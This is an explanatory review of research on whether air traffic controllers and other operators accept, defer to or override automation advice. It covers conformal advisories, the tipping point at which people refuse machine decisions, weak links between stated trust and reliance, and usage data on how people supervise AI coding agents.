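The MAHALO researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice with a fuller explanation. Transparency had no significant overall effect, and controllers tended to respond less well when the explanation was fuller. In the second Italian scenario, for instance, agreement with personal and optimised advice fell as the display showed more information, while agreement with group advice rose.

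Passing distance seems to be part of the reason. The researchers compared the average distance in each controller's own solutions with the distance the optimised advice aimed for, and split the controllers in each scenario into a half closer to the advice and a half farther from it. With the fullest display, the closer half in the second Swedish scenario changed the advised distance by a median of 1.05 miles, and the farther half by 3.24 miles. In the second Italian scenario, the closer half typically didn't change it, and the farther half changed it by 2.57 miles.

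A controller who usually leaves 7 miles between aircraft may accept a suggested turn, drawn as a line on the screen, without working out how far apart it will leave them. If the display also shows that the aircraft will pass 10.5 miles apart, she can see that the turn is larger than she would have made, and she reduces it. The explanation helps her understand the advice better, as intended, and she then sees that she disagrees with it.

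The halves contained only nine controllers each in Italy and seven each in Sweden. Seven measures, three levels of transparency and four scenarios also make 84 comparisons possible, and about four of those would be significant by chance. The researchers found 11 significant differences. The closer half responded more favourably in ten of them, which makes the pattern more believable than any single result.

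Lower acceptance was not necessarily a failure, since transparency is not meant to make people accept all advice. All the advisories in MAHALO were meant to keep the aircraft safely apart, and whether 7 or 10.5 miles is better depends on how much extra flying a wider margin justifies. Westin and colleagues conclude that designers should judge transparency by whether it helps people make an informed decision, even if they decide to change the advice.

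### Copying people and improving on them

Westin discusses a list of arguments that Kirwan and Flynn compiled about the Controller Resolution Assistant. One objection is that software that uses controllers' strategies may offer nothing they could not do themselves, and will repeat their mistakes. The arguments in favour are that these strategies have worked over a long time, and that controllers can quickly see why the software chose a solution and notice when something has gone wrong.

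The value of a better solution also depends on how often people accept it. Suppose an unfamiliar advisory would save 4 miles of flying and controllers accept it 56.6% of the time, as they did their colleagues' solutions in MUFASA. It then saves about 2.3 miles on average each time the software offers it. A more familiar advisory that saves 3 miles would achieve about the same average if controllers accepted it 75% of the time. Under these assumptions, designers could give up a quarter of the saving to make the advisory more familiar without reducing the average. An exact copy of what the controller would have done saves no miles, though it may still save her time and effort.

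This favours software that matches people in a few important respects and optimises the rest. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust certain settings, and consider the passing distance the most promising. A controller could set a minimum of 7 miles, and the software would look for the most efficient solution that meets it. In the example of the two crossing aircraft, raising the distance from 5.4 to 7 miles increases the total turn from 22 to about 29 degrees, and the display could show the controller this increase. MAHALO did not test such a setting, but controllers who slightly changed the heading to adjust the distance were already doing much the same thing by hand.

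An adjustable margin would let her state her preference directly. The personal networks failed because they had to infer preferences from a handful of inconsistent solutions. She and the software could still disagree, since it might turn the aircraft she would have left alone or wait longer than she likes.

Another proposal from the follow-up study is to start with advice that closely matches each controller's way of solving problems and move gradually towards better solutions as trust develops. The software would then act partly as a trainer. However, conformance can raise trust and acceptance whether or not the system performs well, which Westin regards as an ethical problem for designers. A controller who has come to believe the software thinks as she does may check its later advice less carefully.

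Advice tailored to each controller could also make teamwork harder. Controllers hand traffic over to one another and often work in pairs, so they need to understand each other's plans. Training therefore encourages similar working styles, and software that reinforced each person's habits would work against that training.

None of these experiments deliberately included dangerous advice. They show that people are more willing to accept a safe solution when it resembles their own, but not whether people would notice if a similar solution were unsafe. Researchers could test this by replaying a controller's own solution in traffic where an additional aircraft makes it unsafe, then comparing how often she rejects it with how often she rejects a colleague's equally unsafe solution.

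## The view that people object to losing the decision

In the experiments on strategic conformance, controllers could always change an advisory or use their own solution instead. The fourth explanation is that people value that freedom in itself and resist when a machine takes the decision from them, even if they trust the machine, understand it and would have chosen the same solution.

### The tipping point

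In the doctoral thesis *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier looked for the "tipping point", the level of automation at which controllers stop accepting it. Controllers answered an online survey about two hypothetical decision-making tools, so the study measured whether they said they would accept the tools, not whether they used them. They stopped being willing to accept the automation at the level where the tool made the decision instead of them.

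Trust, job satisfaction, age and other traditional predictors explained only 4 to 7% of the variance in controllers' willingness. Which predictors mattered also depended on the tool's purpose.

Variance measures how much people's answers differ from the average. Explained variance is the share that disappears when a researcher predicts each person's answer from other facts about them:

Explained variance = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors ÷ variance of the answers)

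Suppose controllers rate their willingness from 0 to 10, and guessing the average for every controller is typically wrong by 2 points (the standard deviation). A prediction that explains 7% of the variance reduces that error only to 1.93 points. For a single predictor, explaining 4 to 7% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.20 to 0.26, a little below the 0.31 between trust and use in Jieun Lee's milk plant study.

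These figures are weaker evidence against the trust view than they seem. Explained variance concerns the differences between controllers, but the tipping point is something they share. If all controllers distrusted decision-making machines equally, trust would explain none of the differences between them, but it could still be the reason they all refused.

The tipping point also has more than one possible cause. A wrong decision can do more harm than a wrong warning, so even controllers who cared nothing about authority might need to trust a tool more before letting it decide.

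### What controllers enjoy and what they would hand over

Because trust and job satisfaction explained so little, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson looked for other reasons in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology* (2011). They interviewed 20 controllers from one central European provider for about half an hour each. The controllers had an average of 15 years' experience.

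The controllers could give several answers to each question. Of the 39 answers about what motivated them, 15 were about radar work, including finding and solving traffic conflicts, and nine were "challenge". Of the 24 answers about what they disliked, nine were "no traffic" and six were that they disliked nothing. A machine that solves traffic conflicts would take away work that controllers enjoy and might leave them with more of the inactivity they dislike.

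Bekier and colleagues infer from the interview answers that flight data management, standard coordination and the transfer of aircraft between sectors would be easier to automate than conflict resolution, though the interviewers did not ask directly which tasks controllers would hand over.

They also asked about the controllers' current tools and about what a new one would need. They sorted the answers into three groups:

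| | Ease of use | Suitability for the job | Quality, such as reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good features of current tools (43 answers) | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| Bad features of current tools (31 answers) | 45% | 35% | 19% |
| Requirements for a new tool (51 answers) | 53% | 22% | 25% |

Controllers seldom praised a tool for being reliable, perhaps because they took reliability for granted. They mostly complained about tools that were awkward to use and distracted them from the traffic. Some resistance to new automation may therefore be a reaction to bad design, which designers can fix without changing who makes the decisions.

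The last question was whether automation could currently perform the core tasks of air traffic control better than people. All 20 controllers said no, but Bekier and colleagues acknowledge that the question was leading. It was also about the machine's ability, not the controller's authority. Someone who thinks a machine does the job worse has reason to distrust it, so the unanimous answer fits the trust view at least as well as the view that people object to losing the decision.

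Other surveys of controllers have found a similar preference for help over replacement. Langford, Kille and colleagues (2022) surveyed current and former Australian controllers, who were more willing to accept tools that assisted them than tools that took over their decisions and authority. In a questionnaire by Svensson and Peukert (*User experiences and expectations towards automation and safety in air traffic control*), controllers said they did not want to become the automation's backup. They expected automation to increase, but also expected more work, less safety and poorer awareness of the traffic.

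### The threshold outside the profession

Controllers may want to keep the decision to protect their jobs or their professional pride. In a further experiment, Bekier therefore presented various levels of automation to people who were not controllers. They had the same tipping point as controllers, so neither job security nor professional pride can be the whole explanation. The three groups of features from the interviews barely predicted these people's acceptance.

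The tipping point can move, however. In a separate experiment, 40 people trained on a computer-based air traffic control program and then did one exercise with automation and one without, in an order that varied from person to person. After the exercise with automation, their tipping point was lower, meaning they were less willing to accept high levels of automation.

This result fits poorly with the trust view, which implies that people will accept more automation once they have seen it work. The participants may have thought this automation was poor, or realised how little it left for them to do. The result shows that experience can lower acceptance, but it comes from a single session with one program, and a better tool or months of use might raise acceptance.

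### What happens when the automation fails

Refusing automation can be reasonable even if the machine usually decides better than the person. A controller who remains responsible for the traffic has to notice and correct the machine's mistakes, which may become harder as the machine does more.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with an aid that detected traffic conflicts. They simulated "Free Flight", a proposed system in which pilots choose their own routes and are mainly responsible for keeping their distance from other aircraft. Controllers manage the overall flow and step in only if two aircraft get too close. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting one particular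 conflict without it.

That aid only provided information, so a failure can harm performance even when the machine makes no decisions. This does not always happen. One of the FAA's *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* describes a similar monitoring task in which people had to catch traffic conflicts that a computer aid had missed. The researchers expected the aid to make people less alert and worse at detecting these conflicts, but the results did not support this.

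Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments from several fields in a meta-analysis to find out whether failures do more harm at higher degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation, ranked people's results, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if they are exactly opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

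| As the degree of automation rose | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt when it broke down. Onnasch and colleagues then looked at the six experiments in which one system only provided information and another also helped to choose the action. For these, tau rose to +0.68 while the automation worked and fell to −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people keep better track of the situation when they choose the action themselves.

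This boundary is close to the controllers' tipping point, which makes their resistance look sensible. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is an average of just two taus, about −0.82 and −1. The method counts whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was, so a tau near −1 means that people consistently did worse with more automation, but not necessarily much worse.

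Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They think that complex systems are fundamentally different from the simple ones in most experiments, and that researchers should base design principles on studies of complex systems. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

To illustrate how much a loss of vigilance could matter, suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool chooses a bad solution for 100 out of 100,000 traffic conflicts. Controllers who make the final choice catch 95 of them, while controllers who only supervise the tool catch 70. The number of bad solutions that get through then rises from 5 to 30, and the tool would have to make one sixth as many mistakes to bring it back to 5. The tool might still be worth having if it also prevented many of the controllers' own mistakes, as the better routine performance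 in the meta-analysis suggests it could.

### Skill and responsibility

Controllers who rarely solve traffic conflicts may also get worse at solving them. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group* (2024), from the international controllers' federation, traces this concern to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts observed that operators' practical skills would eventually decline. He argued that people in air traffic control should have active roles. The same problem later became known as one of the "ironies of automation," because automation leaves people the hardest situations while taking away the practice they need to handle them.

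The federation objects to moving controllers "from a control position into a monitoring or managing position" and says staying in control is important. It does not oppose new technology as such, and in its report it asks for "technology that makes us smarter – not smarter technology." A union-like body has an interest in keeping its members necessary, but this does not make the argument about skill wrong.

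In Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022), the researcher Rieth says that controllers are more likely to feel a loss of autonomy and competence once automation moves from handling information to handling decisions. Rieth's team favours adaptable automation, which lets people change the level of automation as they work, partly because it may counteract both this feeling and the decline in skill.

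Responsibility gives controllers another reason for caution. The US National Academies expected controllers to stay responsible for the safe and efficient flow of traffic as automation increased, and regarded some system failures as inevitable. If the law holds a controller responsible for a collision, she has good reason to want the authority to prevent it. In the invented example, she might have to answer for all 30 bad solutions that got through but get no credit for the mistakes the tool prevented. A reasonable choice for her could therefore differ from the safest one for passengers.

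Drogoul and Palanque (2024), in *Collaboration with Automation*, treat control, authority and responsibility as separate things that can each move between person and machine. Roughly, control is doing the work, authority is the right to decide, and responsibility is having to answer for the result. When a machine serves as a tool or an assistant, the person keeps both authority and responsibility. When person and machine are equal partners, they share them. (A machine cannot be punished, so in practice its share of the responsibility would presumably fall on its maker or on the organisation that uses it.)

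The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates aviation safety in the EU, sorts AI systems along similar lines. Drogoul and Palanque describe its classes as they stood in autumn 2024:

| Class | Relationship between person and AI |
|---|---|
| 1A | The AI augments the person's abilities |
| 1B | The AI helps the person make decisions and choose actions |
| 2A | The two cooperate, with distinct goals |
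| 2B | The two collaborate towards the same goal |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, but the person can override it |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts, and the person cannot override it |

EASA intends class 3B for cases such as an operator who is no longer able to supervise. Drogoul and Palanque expect that for some years only systems that leave authority with people will be usable. Their example is an AI system for spotting objects on runways, which was about 94% accurate in a test. It found 1,566 objects but missed 215, or about one in eight, which is poor for a job where a missed object can damage an aircraft.

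The classes also show that people can lose the decision by degrees. In class 3A, the machine decides, but the person has a veto. A veto is worth little if the controller has only seconds to use it or no longer follows the traffic closely enough to know when to use it.

### Controllers who accepted a machine's proposals

In a simulation for the FAA, Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013) studied how controllers respond when a tool proposes solutions and leaves the choice to them (*Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*). Twelve working controllers took part in pairs, each with a radar controller and an associate who helped with planning and coordination. During each 50-minute run, traffic rose from about a third of the sector's normal limit to one and a half times that limit. In some runs neither controller had the tool, in others only the associate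 had it, and in the rest both did.

When a controller began to enter an instruction for an aircraft in a predicted traffic conflict, the tool offered solutions. It could also rank solutions for both aircraft. In one example, its top choice was turning one aircraft five degrees to the right and sending it directly to a waypoint two minutes later. Other options included descending either aircraft. The controllers could choose any of these, enter something else or ignore the menu, so they kept the decision.

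The controllers generally accepted the tool, in that they rated it as useful. Seven of the 12 wanted it at both positions, three only for the associate, and one only for the radar controller, while one saw no need for it. On a scale from −5 to 5, they rated its effect on their work at a mildly favourable 1.08. Their workload ratings were no lower with the tool, although they had received little training on it. They had fewer urgent conflict alerts with the tool, which suggests that they solved problems earlier.

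The controllers had more reservations about the solutions, and rated the number of unacceptable ones at −1.25. Controllers normally keep eastbound aircraft at odd-numbered altitudes and westbound aircraft at even-numbered ones, but the tool sometimes recommended an altitude meant for the opposite direction. The controllers disregarded these recommendations and picked another altitude. They also disliked turning an aircraft in front of crossing traffic, even where this was safe. They lost time to these mismatches, but could refuse the solutions they disliked.

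Two comments suggest what might change if the controllers had less freedom. One controller said the tool "hurts your scan because you rely on it too much". Another, who wanted the tool only at the radar position, complained that the associate sometimes made decisions the radar controller would not have made. Some resistance to losing the decision may therefore have little to do with machines, since people can also object when a colleague decides for them.

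These results fit the tipping-point account but do not test it, because the tool never made the decision. Hah and colleagues had not yet analysed what controllers did after opening the menus, so the evidence of acceptance comes from ratings, not from how often controllers used a proposed solution.

Another experiment, *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, varied how much a system intervened in people's decisions. More support increased participants' frustration and lowered their acceptance, without improving their workload ratings. The researchers recommend giving people better-integrated information instead and leaving them full authority over decisions, at least until systems can better infer what a person intends.

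### When the machine solves traffic conflicts itself

NASA did let a machine take the decision in a simulation in 2012, which Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, later analysed. Five front-line managers from the FAA worked as radar controllers in neighbouring sectors, through four stages of increasing automation:

| Stage | Aircraft per sector | What the automation did | Who decided on the solution |
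|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | Predicted traffic conflicts | The controller |
| Minimum | 22 | Also checked routes that the controller tried out | The controller |
| Moderate | 27 | Also proposed solutions | The controller |
| Maximum | 36 | Solved traffic conflicts itself, within set limits | The machine, unless the controller stepped in |

In the last stage, controllers supervised the automation and dealt with the problems it referred to them. They could also block it from acting on particular aircraft and handle those themselves. This resembles EASA's class 3A, because the machine made the decisions but the controller could veto them.

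Controllers still solved some traffic conflicts themselves in this last stage. They usually acted soon after the system detected a problem, while the automation often waited about twice as long. It was set not to act until eight minutes before the aircraft would come too close, which gave controllers time to act first. Mercer and colleagues suggest that controllers in the busier stages may have tried to get ahead of the extra work they expected. They may also have preferred to make the decisions themselves, and the timing data cannot separate these explanations.

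The automation and the controllers also solved problems differently. The automation rarely changed an aircraft's altitude, while controllers did so in about a quarter or more of the most common types of traffic conflict. Mercer and colleagues warn that this difference could disrupt teamwork. A controller who stepped in might therefore have been protecting her authority, or she might have preferred her own method, as strategic conformance would predict.

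The simulation shows that controllers can work under such an arrangement, but not that they would want to. Mercer and colleagues analysed how controllers and automation solved traffic conflicts, not whether the controllers would accept such a system at work. Traffic, communication equipment and the machine's authority also increased together, so comparing the stages cannot isolate the effect of authority.

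*Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, a 2015 NASA study by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, tested a narrower division of work. Eight retired controllers decided how to resolve traffic conflicts under two conditions. In one, they watched the traffic and found the conflicts themselves. In the other, the screen hid all aircraft until the automation found a conflict, then showed the traffic with the two aircraft highlighted.

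| Solutions issued within 30 seconds of detection | Controller detected the conflict | Machine detected the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 56% | 46% |
| 20% more traffic | 64% | 51% |
| Overall | 59% | 49% |

The controllers were slower when the machine detected conflicts, even though they kept the decision. Part of the difference may come from the method. When the hidden traffic reappeared, overlapping labels sometimes cluttered the screen, and controllers may have had to move them before acting. In the other condition, timing started only when a controller typed that there was a conflict, so a late entry made the response look faster than it was. The experiment also differed from proposed uses of automation, because no one proposes to hide the traffic from working controllers.

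Screen recordings showed that controllers who had been watching the traffic sometimes delayed an instruction as part of a larger plan for several aircraft. When the machine detected the conflicts, controllers tended to solve each one as soon as it appeared.

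## Whether stated trust predicts what people do

If trust decides whether people defer to a system or override it, people who say they trust it more should override it less. Testing this requires both a rating of people's trust and a record of what they do.

Some researchers still treat trust and reliance as the same thing, which makes it true by definition that trust predicts reliance. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) counts a physician as trusting an AI system's output if the physician gives it the highest of three ranks for reliance.

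### A small correlation across people

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. The average correlation across people was low, so those who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

Patton's dissertation contains an earlier, more detailed version of the review. Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the field's main conference for "trust" together with "dependence", "compliance" or "reliance". Patton included studies that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence as behaviour, either switching the automation on or agreeing with it. Fourteen articles covered the general relationship between trust and dependence. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so trust explained about 2% of the variance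 in dependence.

To see how little that is, suppose someone picks two people at random from a group. If trust and dependence both follow a normal curve, the probability that the more trusting person also depends more on the automation is:

Probability = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

Here r is the correlation, and the arcsine is in radians. A correlation of 0.15 gives 55%, slightly better than a coin toss. The highest correlation in the review, from six operators in Muir and Moray's milk plant study, gives 75%.

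The relationship across people is weak however one calculates the average, but the average is not very precise. Chien and colleagues' experiment with simulated drones supplies five of the 25 correlations. If each correlation is weighted by the number of participants Patton lists for it, that experiment has about half the total weight, and leaving it out lowers the average from 0.16 to 0.10. Patton also notes that one article reported the size of a significant correlation but not of a non-significant one, which may have raised the average slightly.

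Trust was more closely related to how much people watched the automation. People who trusted it more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. Patton suggests that eye movements may be the best behavioural measure of trust, but that average comes from only 41 people in two studies. It also excludes a third study, in which people had to choose to open extra information and those who trusted the automation more did so more often.

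Patton and Wickens separately examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. If an improvement to a tool raised average trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale, for instance, use might rise by only 10 percentage points. A designer who asked users how much they trusted the new version would then expect too large an increase in use. (The exact factor depends on how one puts a rating and a behaviour on the same scale.)

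Trust and dependence do rise together in these experiments. Patton cites three studies in which trust mediated the effect of reliability on dependence, as the trust view predicts. Making a machine more reliable can therefore raise both trust and dependence, even though differences in trust between people only weakly predict who will use the machine more.

### Seventeen Army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, measured trust in automation and use of it among 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators did four computer tasks at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance on that task fell too low.

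Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in a 12-item questionnaire about their trust in this particular system.

Aviators with more general trust also reported more trust in the system. But neither rating predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they followed a prompt. They also used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. The task made a large difference to whether they switched it on themselves:

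| Task | Trials in which aviators switched the automation on unprompted |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 of 68 (87%) |
| Tracking a target | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Handling communications | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| Monitoring systems | 24 of 68 (35%) |

Workload predicted whether participants followed prompts. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Busy people may accept help because they have no attention to spare, whatever they think of the system.

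The study's failure to find a link with trust is weak evidence that none exists. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have missed a relationship as weak as the average in Patton's review, or one twice as strong. Ranes and colleagues also suggest that the aviators found both 70% and 90% reliability good enough. They do not report whether trust differed between the two reliability levels. If it didn't, the experiment could not show how a change in trust affects use.

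The differences between tasks are harder to explain by trust. The aviators rated their trust once per trial, for the system as a whole, so the same rating covered a task they usually handed over and one they usually kept. They might have trusted the automation more for tracking than for communications, but only a separate rating for each task could show this.

### False alerts in control rooms

If distrust leads people to ignore machines, the effect should be easy to see where machines often give false alarms. Air traffic controllers' radar software issues a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will soon come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar recordings of 497 of these alerts at five facilities. The researchers noted whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path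 in response, how long that took and whether the aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues looked for a "cry-wolf" effect, in which false alerts teach people to ignore true ones. But facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or late responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation.

Controllers often acted before the alert appeared, which may explain the absence of a cry-wolf effect. They could see the aircraft on their screens and did not need the alert to notice the problem. A controller who thought the alerts were useless would still turn an aircraft she saw was in danger, and the recordings would show a prompt response. The absence of the effect therefore does not show that controllers trusted the alerts. Wickens and colleagues also compared only five facilities, so they could easily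 have missed a moderate effect.

The FAA's count of unnecessary alerts points the same way. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai estimated the share of alerts that were unnecessary from how long alerts lasted and how often and when controllers responded:

| | En-route facilities | Facilities near airports |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts | 62% | 44% |
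| Warnings that an aircraft is too low | 91% | 61% |

An alert can be true and still unnecessary, for example because the controller has already told one of the pilots to turn. This may partly explain why the en-route figure is higher than the 47% of alerts that were false in the other study. The FAA estimates cannot show how often controllers ignored alerts that mattered, because they are based partly on the controllers' responses.

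### Equal trust and opposite behaviour

Neither of these field studies measured trust. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, measured it in a simulation in which 68 people monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Some versions of the aid tended to give false alarms, while others tended to miss real dangers. In earlier experiments, one kind of error may have had more effect simply because people noticed it more, so Jackson and colleagues made both equally noticeable.

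Missed dangers and false alarms reduced trust by similar amounts but affected behaviour differently. Sensibly, people complied with warnings more often when the aid tended to miss dangers, and relied on its silence more often when it tended to give false alarms.

Two groups of people can therefore give similar trust ratings but behave in opposite ways. Supporters of the trust view could reply that people trusted the aid's warnings and its silences to different degrees, and that a questionnaire about the whole aid combined the two. Trust would then be more useful for predicting behaviour, but only if researchers measured it separately for warnings and silences.

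### Problems with the questionnaires

People who think trust affects how others use automation have reason to blame the questionnaires when stated trust fails to predict behavior. Patton cites a review that found more than 30 ways of measuring trust in automation. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024), by Yamani, Long and colleagues, compares two of them using data from earlier experiments. One is a widely used questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, with items on trust and distrust. The other, by Chancey and colleagues, covers the three bases of trust that Lee and See describe: performance, process and purpose.

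The two questionnaires were only weakly related, although both are meant to measure trust in automation. Trust and distrust were also separate factors in Jian's questionnaire, so distrust is not just low trust. Ranes and colleagues used this questionnaire with the Army aviators and analysed its total score. If only distrust affects behaviour, a total that also includes trust could hide the effect.

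Random measurement error also weakens correlations. A standard formula shows by how much:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(precision of the trust measure × precision of the behaviour measure)

Precision here is the share of a measure's variance that is not random error. If it is 0.8 for trust and 0.6 for behaviour, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true correlation of about 0.22. For the true correlation to be 0.5, the two precisions would have to multiply to 0.09, for example if both were 0.3. Random error is therefore unlikely to be making a strong relationship look weak in most of these studies. The formula does not correct for a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing, however precisely.

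The small samples make individual correlations unreliable in both directions. This helps to explain why the correlations in Patton's list range from −0.23 to 0.71, but not why their average is low.

### Changes within one person

A better defence is that trust may track changes in one person's behaviour even if it does not predict who overrides more, because people also differ in other ways. Under Lee and Moray's rule, for example, an operator who trusts the automation but is very self-confident may override it more than one who trusts it less.

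In the following invented example, three operators use the same tool, first when it is 70% reliable and then when it is 90% reliable. They rate their trust from 0 to 10.

| Operator | Trust at 70% | Defers at 70% | Trust at 90% | Defers at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 60% | 6 | 70% |
| Ben | 5 | 45% | 7 | 55% |
| Chloe | 6 | 60% | 8 | 70% |

At either level of reliability, trust and deferring have zero correlation across the three operators. Chloe trusts the tool more than Ana but defers just as often, and Ben defers least although his trust falls between theirs. But when the tool becomes more reliable, each operator's trust rises by two points and each defers 10 percentage points more often.

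A regression can separate the two patterns:

Deferring = k + B × (person's average trust) + W × (trust now − person's average trust)

B measures whether more trusting people defer more, and W measures whether people defer more when they trust more than usual. In the example, B is zero and W is five percentage points per point of trust. Treating all six pairs of numbers as coming from different people would give a correlation of 0.45, which describes neither pattern.

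John Lee's time-series model, based on data from the same operators over time, is some evidence that the pattern holds within individuals. But trust may not cause the change. The operators in the table might defer more and report more trust simply because they see that the tool's advice has improved, even if trust itself has no effect on how often they defer.

### What experienced users of AI agents do

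Laboratory sessions usually last an hour or two, so they show little about how people change over months of use. Software companies have records that cover longer periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked.

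| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Users who approved more automatically also interrupted the agent in a larger share of turns, a turn being a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. This suggests that deferring and overriding are not opposite ends of one scale. Anthropic attributes the pattern to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article from the technology news site The Decoder, describes the rise in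 interruptions as small. It is four percentage points, though that nearly doubles the rate.

More interruptions do not necessarily mean more overriding. A new user who rejects an action at the approval prompt also overrides the agent, but the interruption rate does not count these rejections. Some interruptions also don't reflect disagreement. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

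Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but it measured behaviour and did not ask users about their trust. Users may have changed the settings because they got tired of approving routine commands. People who were willing to give the agent freedom from the start may also have been more likely to stay for 750 sessions, in which case the figures partly compare different people. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that users of another coding agent, at the Brazilian company Zup, started in a mode that required approval and switched to an autonomous one as their confidence grew. This fits Anthropic's interpretation, but it is the developers' own observation of their users.

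The kind of decision seems to matter here, as it did for the aviators. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* that Claude Code's users approved 97% of its requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Overall trust in the agent can hardly explain this gap. A plan gives the user something substantial to disagree with, while a request to run one command may seem like a formality.

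Companies can also change behaviour without changing anyone's trust. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Since then, a session without manual approvals may only mean that the user did not change the default.

Interview studies have found further reasons why people defer. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), how closely software practitioners supervised agents depended on risk, task complexity and time pressure, as well as trust. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who deferred because they could not check the work. One who knew nothing about a software library said, "I usually will have to trust the model." The researchers interpret this as trust by necessity. Under Lee and See's definition, the developer could have been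 depending on the model without trusting it much, because there was no better option.

People may not know how much they defer to automation. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts work through a policy question with an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. If people overlook an influence on choices they have just made, their stated trust may also be a poor predictor of what they will do next.

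### Testing trust when people disagree with the machine

None of these studies tested whether people who disagree with the machine are less likely to override it when they trust it more. Ranes and colleagues tested trust, workload and task difficulty as separate predictors of use, although they call the last two mediators. Jackson and colleagues measured how errors changed trust, and the field studies of alerts and Anthropic's usage data did not measure trust. Chien and colleagues came closest, because they found a weaker correlation between trust and acceptance when the display highlighted conflicts. But they compared displays, not people who agreed with the route and people who disagreed with it.

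This gap could explain part of the low average correlation. In the earlier invented example of moderation, full trust cut overriding from 85% to 25% among people who disagreed with the machine, while those who agreed overrode it 5% of the time either way. If people disagree with one advisory in ten, they override 13% of all advisories with no trust and 7% with full trust. Full trust therefore lowers overriding by 60 percentage points when people disagree but by only six points overall, so a study that recorded only the overall rate could easily miss the effect.

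Researchers could test this with air traffic controllers and an advisory tool:

1. The controllers solve a set of traffic conflicts several times by hand, so that the researchers can find the cases in which each controller has a consistent preference.
2. Half of the controllers, chosen at random, then practise with a tool whose altitude display is sometimes wrong. The other half practise with a tool that has no fault. All aircraft fly at one altitude and all advisories are turns, so the fault has no bearing on the advice.
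3. The controllers rate their trust in the tool and their confidence in themselves. They then receive advisories, half of which match their own preference and half of which propose a different but equally safe turn.
4. The groups swap tools, practise again and repeat the ratings and the test.

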